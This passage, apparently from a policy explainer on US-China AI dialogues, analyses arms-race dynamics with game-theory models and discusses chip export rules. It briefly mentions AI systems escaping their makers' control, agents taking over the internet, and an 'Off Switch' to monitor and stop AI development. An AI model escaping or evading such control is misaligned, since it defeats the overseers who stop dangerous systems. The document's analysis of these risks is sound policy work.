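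The meetings are probably a poor way to learn what Chinese AI can do, since participants avoid their countries' secrets and American engineers can learn more by downloading Chinese models and reading Chinese papers. The meetings are more useful for learning what Chinese experts fear and which proposals they think their government might accept. Edelman, for example, was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep up. Past exchanges have also simulated conflicts involving AI, which China-US Focus described as especially valuable. These exercises may reveal more than speeches, because an American who watches a Chinese team respond to a simulated crisis may learn how it interprets an ambiguous attack.

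Chinese participants learn about America in the same way, so the US government gains an advantage only if it learns more or makes better use of what it learns, which it does not always try to do. Insights from Track 2 meetings have intelligence value only if they reach officials, but Li argues that the researchers who attend the meetings and the analysts who brief Congress on competition with China work largely separately.

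Americans also harm the dialogues if they make Chu's argument too publicly. A Chinese scientist who believes his American counterparts are looking for weaknesses to exploit will say less, and the authorities who approve his travel may not let him attend.

### Advice to organizers

In October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, Guest and colleagues published advice for people who run such dialogues, focusing on meetings where American and Chinese technical experts discuss AI that escapes its makers' control.

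They advised organizers to find donors without strong political associations. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. They also wanted participants to work together on technical questions instead of bargaining, since evidence can sometimes settle such questions. Participants should be free to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. Organizers should make clear how little influence some participants have, so that Americans do not feel deceived if a Chinese scientist endorses a limit that his institute then ignores.

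Guest and colleagues also recommended publishing a summary of the discussion if the participants agree. Each country may neglect safety because it assumes the other will do the same. A public record that experts on both sides are worried makes this assumption harder to defend.

They based their advice on two handbooks by experienced organizers of unofficial diplomacy, their own knowledge of AI governance, and past international meetings about risky technologies, chiefly Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics. They acknowledged that they had not searched for cases systematically, that the handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often between groups within a country, and that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues themselves. They had no evidence comparing dialogues that followed the advice with dialogues that did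 not. Fynn Heide, one of the three co-authors, now heads the Safe AI Forum, so he has had the chance to apply the advice.

The existing dialogues follow Guest and colleagues' advice unevenly. IDAIS publishes its statements, but it also names everyone who signs them, and Guest and colleagues thought that keeping some names private might help people speak freely. They also suggested not discussing military uses of AI, because the subject encourages participants to think about rivalry. The dialogue between Brookings and CISS focuses mainly on national security, and it has lasted longer than the other main dialogues. The advice to avoid military subjects may be too cautious, at least for former officials who are used to discussing them.

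Guest and colleagues warned that meeting people from a rival country could damage the reputations of experts who care about safety, because outsiders might see it as improper contact with an adversary. They thought inviting people from third countries would reduce this risk. The reaction to the Sanders panel suggests that they were right about the risk but that their solution does little to reduce it. Critics treated the panel as a meeting with China even though one of its four speakers, Krueger, came from a Canadian university.

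## Whether dialogue eases an AI arms race

A joint statement about caution does little for a government that fears falling behind. Xue Lan rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race, saying at the Sanders panel that people should first drop this "inaccurate narrative." But he did not deny that the two countries compete. In Pekingnology's transcript, he describes "a global race" to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, and adds that disruptive innovation has changed who leads in other industries.

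### Whether the two countries are racing

Xue is right that other countries take part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programs in 37 countries researching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental tasks. But few of those programs could afford to build a frontier model today. Sanders told the panel that four major AI companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centers this year. He compared this to paying for the Manhattan Project, America's wartime atomic bomb program, every three weeks.

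Chinese companies spend much less on AI than American ones. Alibaba, one of the largest, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The lower spending might mean that China is not racing, or only that its companies cannot buy enough of the chips they want, since the US government restricts exports of the best ones.

The American government openly says it wants to win the AI race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race," and in September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. China's aims are more mixed. Its 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use the technology, which China can do without reaching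 superintelligence first. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws partly on Bloomberg, describes Beijing as speeding up domestic AI to raise industrial productivity.

The gap between the United States and China is small enough to keep both worried. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favors narrow talks, said that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. The Associated Press noted that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips, The Straits Times reported. Three American security agencies have accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the output of American ones. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI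 companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies would fall further behind without access to American models.

Xue has a good case if "race" means a contest that only two countries can win, with a finish line that both are trying to reach, but his case is much weaker if it means an arms race, in which each side speeds up for fear that the other will get ahead. American officials regularly cite China as a reason to move fast. The best evidence that China is reacting to the United States is in chips, where American restrictions have pushed Chinese companies to develop their own. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other cannot establish a "tech chokepoint" over it. There is much less evidence that fear of the United States has led Beijing to cut safety work.

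Fear of a race can also create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Xue's advice to change the narrative could therefore be sensible even if his description is too optimistic. Whether changing the narrative would be enough depends on what each government stands to gain by racing.

### Two games

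Suppose each government either develops AI carefully or races, and must choose before it knows what the other will do. The table shows what a government gets from each choice in two versions of the problem. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Its own choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Race (first game) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (second game) | 5 | 2 |

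The first game is a "stag hunt," named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt* that the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do.

Let p be the chance that the rival is careful. Care then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is two thirds, and care is better when p is higher. A government that thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of being careful expects 2 from care and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a dialogue convinced it that the chance was 80 percent, it would expect 3.2 from care and 2.8 from racing, and would choose care. Two governments that both prefer mutual care can end up racing in this game only because they doubt each other,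 so reassurance is valuable.

The second game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from taking care, whatever the value of p. Even a government certain that its rival would take care would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Talks that change only what each side expects of the other therefore cannot help.

Verification and penalties can help by changing the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a racer half the time and the penalty is 3, for an average loss of 1.5. Racing now yields 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against another racer, and care is best once p reaches one half. A penalty of 4 would make care at least as good as racing whatever the rival did. Barnett and Scher (2025) propose something similar in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors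 a worldwide halt to frontier AI, and want governments to build an "Off Switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that people who favor racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. They disagreed, partly because they thought such people might overestimate the benefits of winning. According to Responsible Statecraft, the speakers at the Sanders panel went further and regarded a race to superintelligence as suicidal. If winning is worth 5 when the winner keeps control of its AI and nothing otherwise, then a chance of losing control above 20 percent makes racing against a careful rival worth less than 4, and the second game turns into the first.

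Scientists can influence an AI race without promising what their governments will do. They can present evidence of how easily developers could lose control of AI, which may change how much a government values winning. Other scientists can check that evidence. But both governments have to be convinced, because if one still races, the other does best to race too.

### Aumann's objection

Even in the first game, a government's promise to be careful may be no evidence that it will be. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained why in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). A government that has already decided to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants the rival to be careful, and will promise to be careful itself to encourage this. A government that intends to be careful makes the same promise, so the rival cannot use it to tell the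 two apart.

Vincent Crawford, who helped develop the model of cheap talk, made the point more precisely in a 2017 lecture, *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*. The promise is "self-committing" because, if the rival believes it, the government earns 4 by keeping it and only 3 by breaking it. But it is not "self-signaling," because the government wants its rival to believe the promise even when it plans to break it.

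Experiments suggest that Aumann was too pessimistic, at least about how people behave in laboratories. Crawford reported that most players in such games choose the safe option when they cannot communicate, but that messages often lead both players to cooperate. He thought even a message that proves nothing may sway a player who is unsure what the other will do. Conversation in ordinary language seems to work better than choosing from a fixed list of messages, which is a reason to prefer long dialogues to exchanges of official statements.

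*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) also found that communication helped, but how much depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile when each player preferred the other to cooperate regardless of what he did himself. This was Aumann's point, and it describes an arms race well, since a government always prefers a careful rival. Governments also have more at stake than experimental subjects and more practice at deception.

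In his Nobel lecture, Aumann explained that people who deal with each other repeatedly may cooperate, and even show something like trust, out of self-interest. In the second game, suppose that each government will race forever once the other has raced. A government that races first gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, whereas it would get 4 every round if both took care. Care is the better choice if the chance of another round is always more than one in three.

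This works only if each side can discover that the other has cheated, which again requires verification. It also fails if one round can settle the contest for good. A leader who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world from then on does not expect a rival to be able to punish him later. Aumann's lecture also did not recommend disarming to encourage a rival. He said that disarming during the Cold War "would have led to war."

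### What rivals should know about each other

In both games, each side knows what the other can gain. The games leave out how capable the rival is, which governments work hard to find out. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and found that knowing a rival's capability can increase the danger.

Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as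 much as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and with teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
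| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, if both teams know the leader is ahead by 0.3, the other team is willing to give up all its safety to win, because it considers defeat as bad as disaster. To stay ahead, the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader did not know how close its rival was, it would choose its safety level based on its own capability alone, and a highly capable team would feel able to be careful.

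The bottom row shows an exception. When enmity is moderate and skimping on safety matters more than skill, the race is less dangerous if both teams know each other's skill than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can keep teams from building the trust they would need to reach an agreement.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, questioned the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. They added luck to the race and used "decisiveness" to describe how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team that leads by 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 98 percent of the time at 20. In their model, rivals who learn that their capabilities are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety to win. The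 second effect is stronger only when small leads are decisive. In one of their examples, knowing each other's capabilities becomes more dangerous than not knowing them at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

Their main historical example of too little knowledge is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is an example of knowledge speeding up a race, because it publicly showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space and made Washington hurry.

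A rival that knows it is behind may keep racing. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to whether their opponent had just played safe. A theoretical paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, predicts that a weaker competitor will wait before using a risky technology if it is only moderately hostile or far less capable, but may take the risk if it is very hostile.

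If McGuire is right that China is behind but believes it can catch up, Washington and Beijing may be close enough that knowing more about each other's progress would make them hurry. That is a reason, besides the usual concern about secrets, to keep the abilities of unreleased models out of their talks. Discussing released models is less risky, because both sides can already test many of them.

Sharing safety methods has a different effect, because it can let teams take the same precautions with less delay. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if precautions slowed teams only a quarter as much, the effect would be the same as making µ four times larger. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, this would move the race from the bottom row of the table to the middle row and lower the chance of disaster from 67 to 23 percent. A dialogue that reduced the delay for both countries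 would therefore help even if neither trusted the other. The model leaves out the fact that some safety methods also make AI more capable.

An incident channel falls between these cases. When a government reports that an experimental system has escaped, it also reveals that it has a system able to escape. Its rival learns about a danger it may face itself, but may also conclude that it has less time than it thought.

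### The slowdown dispute of 2026

In his September essay, Dario Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down, and wrote that controlling the pace of AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on chips so that China would stay behind. Slowing down and keeping China behind are compatible goals if a country can be careful only when it has a comfortable lead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

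Beijing had reason to see the proposal differently. In the two games, mutual care is worth 4 to each side, but a slowdown that preserved America's lead might be worth much less to China. If it were worth only 1, China would do better with the 2 it gets when both race. China's foreign ministry rejected the calls from American technology executives to slow the development of frontier models, according to Vesti.bg. The outlet also reported that China's leaders treat regulation at home and competition abroad as entirely separate matters and are not inclined to accept outside limits on AI development.

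*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyzes pacts in which the country that is behind in a race gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact needs no outside enforcer if both countries gain by keeping it. When the rewards of winning are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. It would also have some of the drawbacks of a "chips for safety" deal, since the leader could not take its discoveries back.

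Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought the United States was winning, and said on September 26 that it was "not going to be putting on brakes." So neither government has offered to slow down if the other does. Such an offer would at least show whether the other side's refusal was firm. Until one of them makes it, each can cite the other as its reason to continue.

### The November chip rule

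On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to remote access. Earlier rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the companies could still rent them in data centers abroad. The department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

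Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies worldwide and also covers chips already in a data center if the owner later starts renting them to such companies. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a license too, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on.

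The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. So Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was behind the new controls while he led the American side of the AI dialogue. The timing may have had little to do with the summit. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* linked the rule to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that came under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

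In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, controls like these increase safety by widening the leader's lead but reduce it by raising enmity between the teams. If both teams know their positions, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6. If the controls increased the lead to 0.4 but doubled the enmity to 1, its safety would fall to 0.4. Nobody can measure either quantity for the United States and China. A larger lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful and the rival does not become much more hostile.

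John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a message to the Chinese Communist Party, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. Four days earlier, he and two other committee chairmen had asked Congress to put four more measures on chips and computing in the annual defense bill. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, NDTV reported, but Xi still gave Trump a warm welcome. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing was relying on Trump to stop further controls.

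### Cover for a race or a limit on one danger

A skeptic could argue that the Shenzhen meeting let the leaders say they were dealing with the dangers of AI while the race continued. Nothing they are known to have agreed on slows development in either country. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the summit would not change America's choice to compete with China and that nobody should have "excessive illusions."

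Talks give governments an excuse for inaction only if they reduce the pressure to do more, and there is little sign of that so far. Sanders called the plan to discuss AI at the May summit "a good start," and four months later he was demanding a treaty. In November, the pressure in Congress was for tighter chip controls, not for a slowdown, which is the demand that talks might have weakened. The risk of false comfort would grow if the governments announced more agreements that nobody could check.

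Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their lead. Experts who spoke to VOA before the meeting also had modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the easiest first step was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said an incident channel could remain useful when tensions were high, as long as both sides protected sensitive information.

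The Cold War gives some support to both readings. The ABM Treaty prevented missile defenses that would probably have made the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union worse. But the race continued, and in the following years each country put more warheads on its missiles.

Rivals can most easily limit a danger when neither gains by ignoring it, which is why the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons was easy to accept. Conventional weapons are harder to limit because an army whose drones can fire without waiting for a person may defeat one whose drones cannot. Each side is therefore tempted to remove the human before the other does, as in the second game. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding applies to a "major military operation," in which commanders usually have time to decide. His description leaves out small, fast engagements, where the temptation to remove the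 human is greater.
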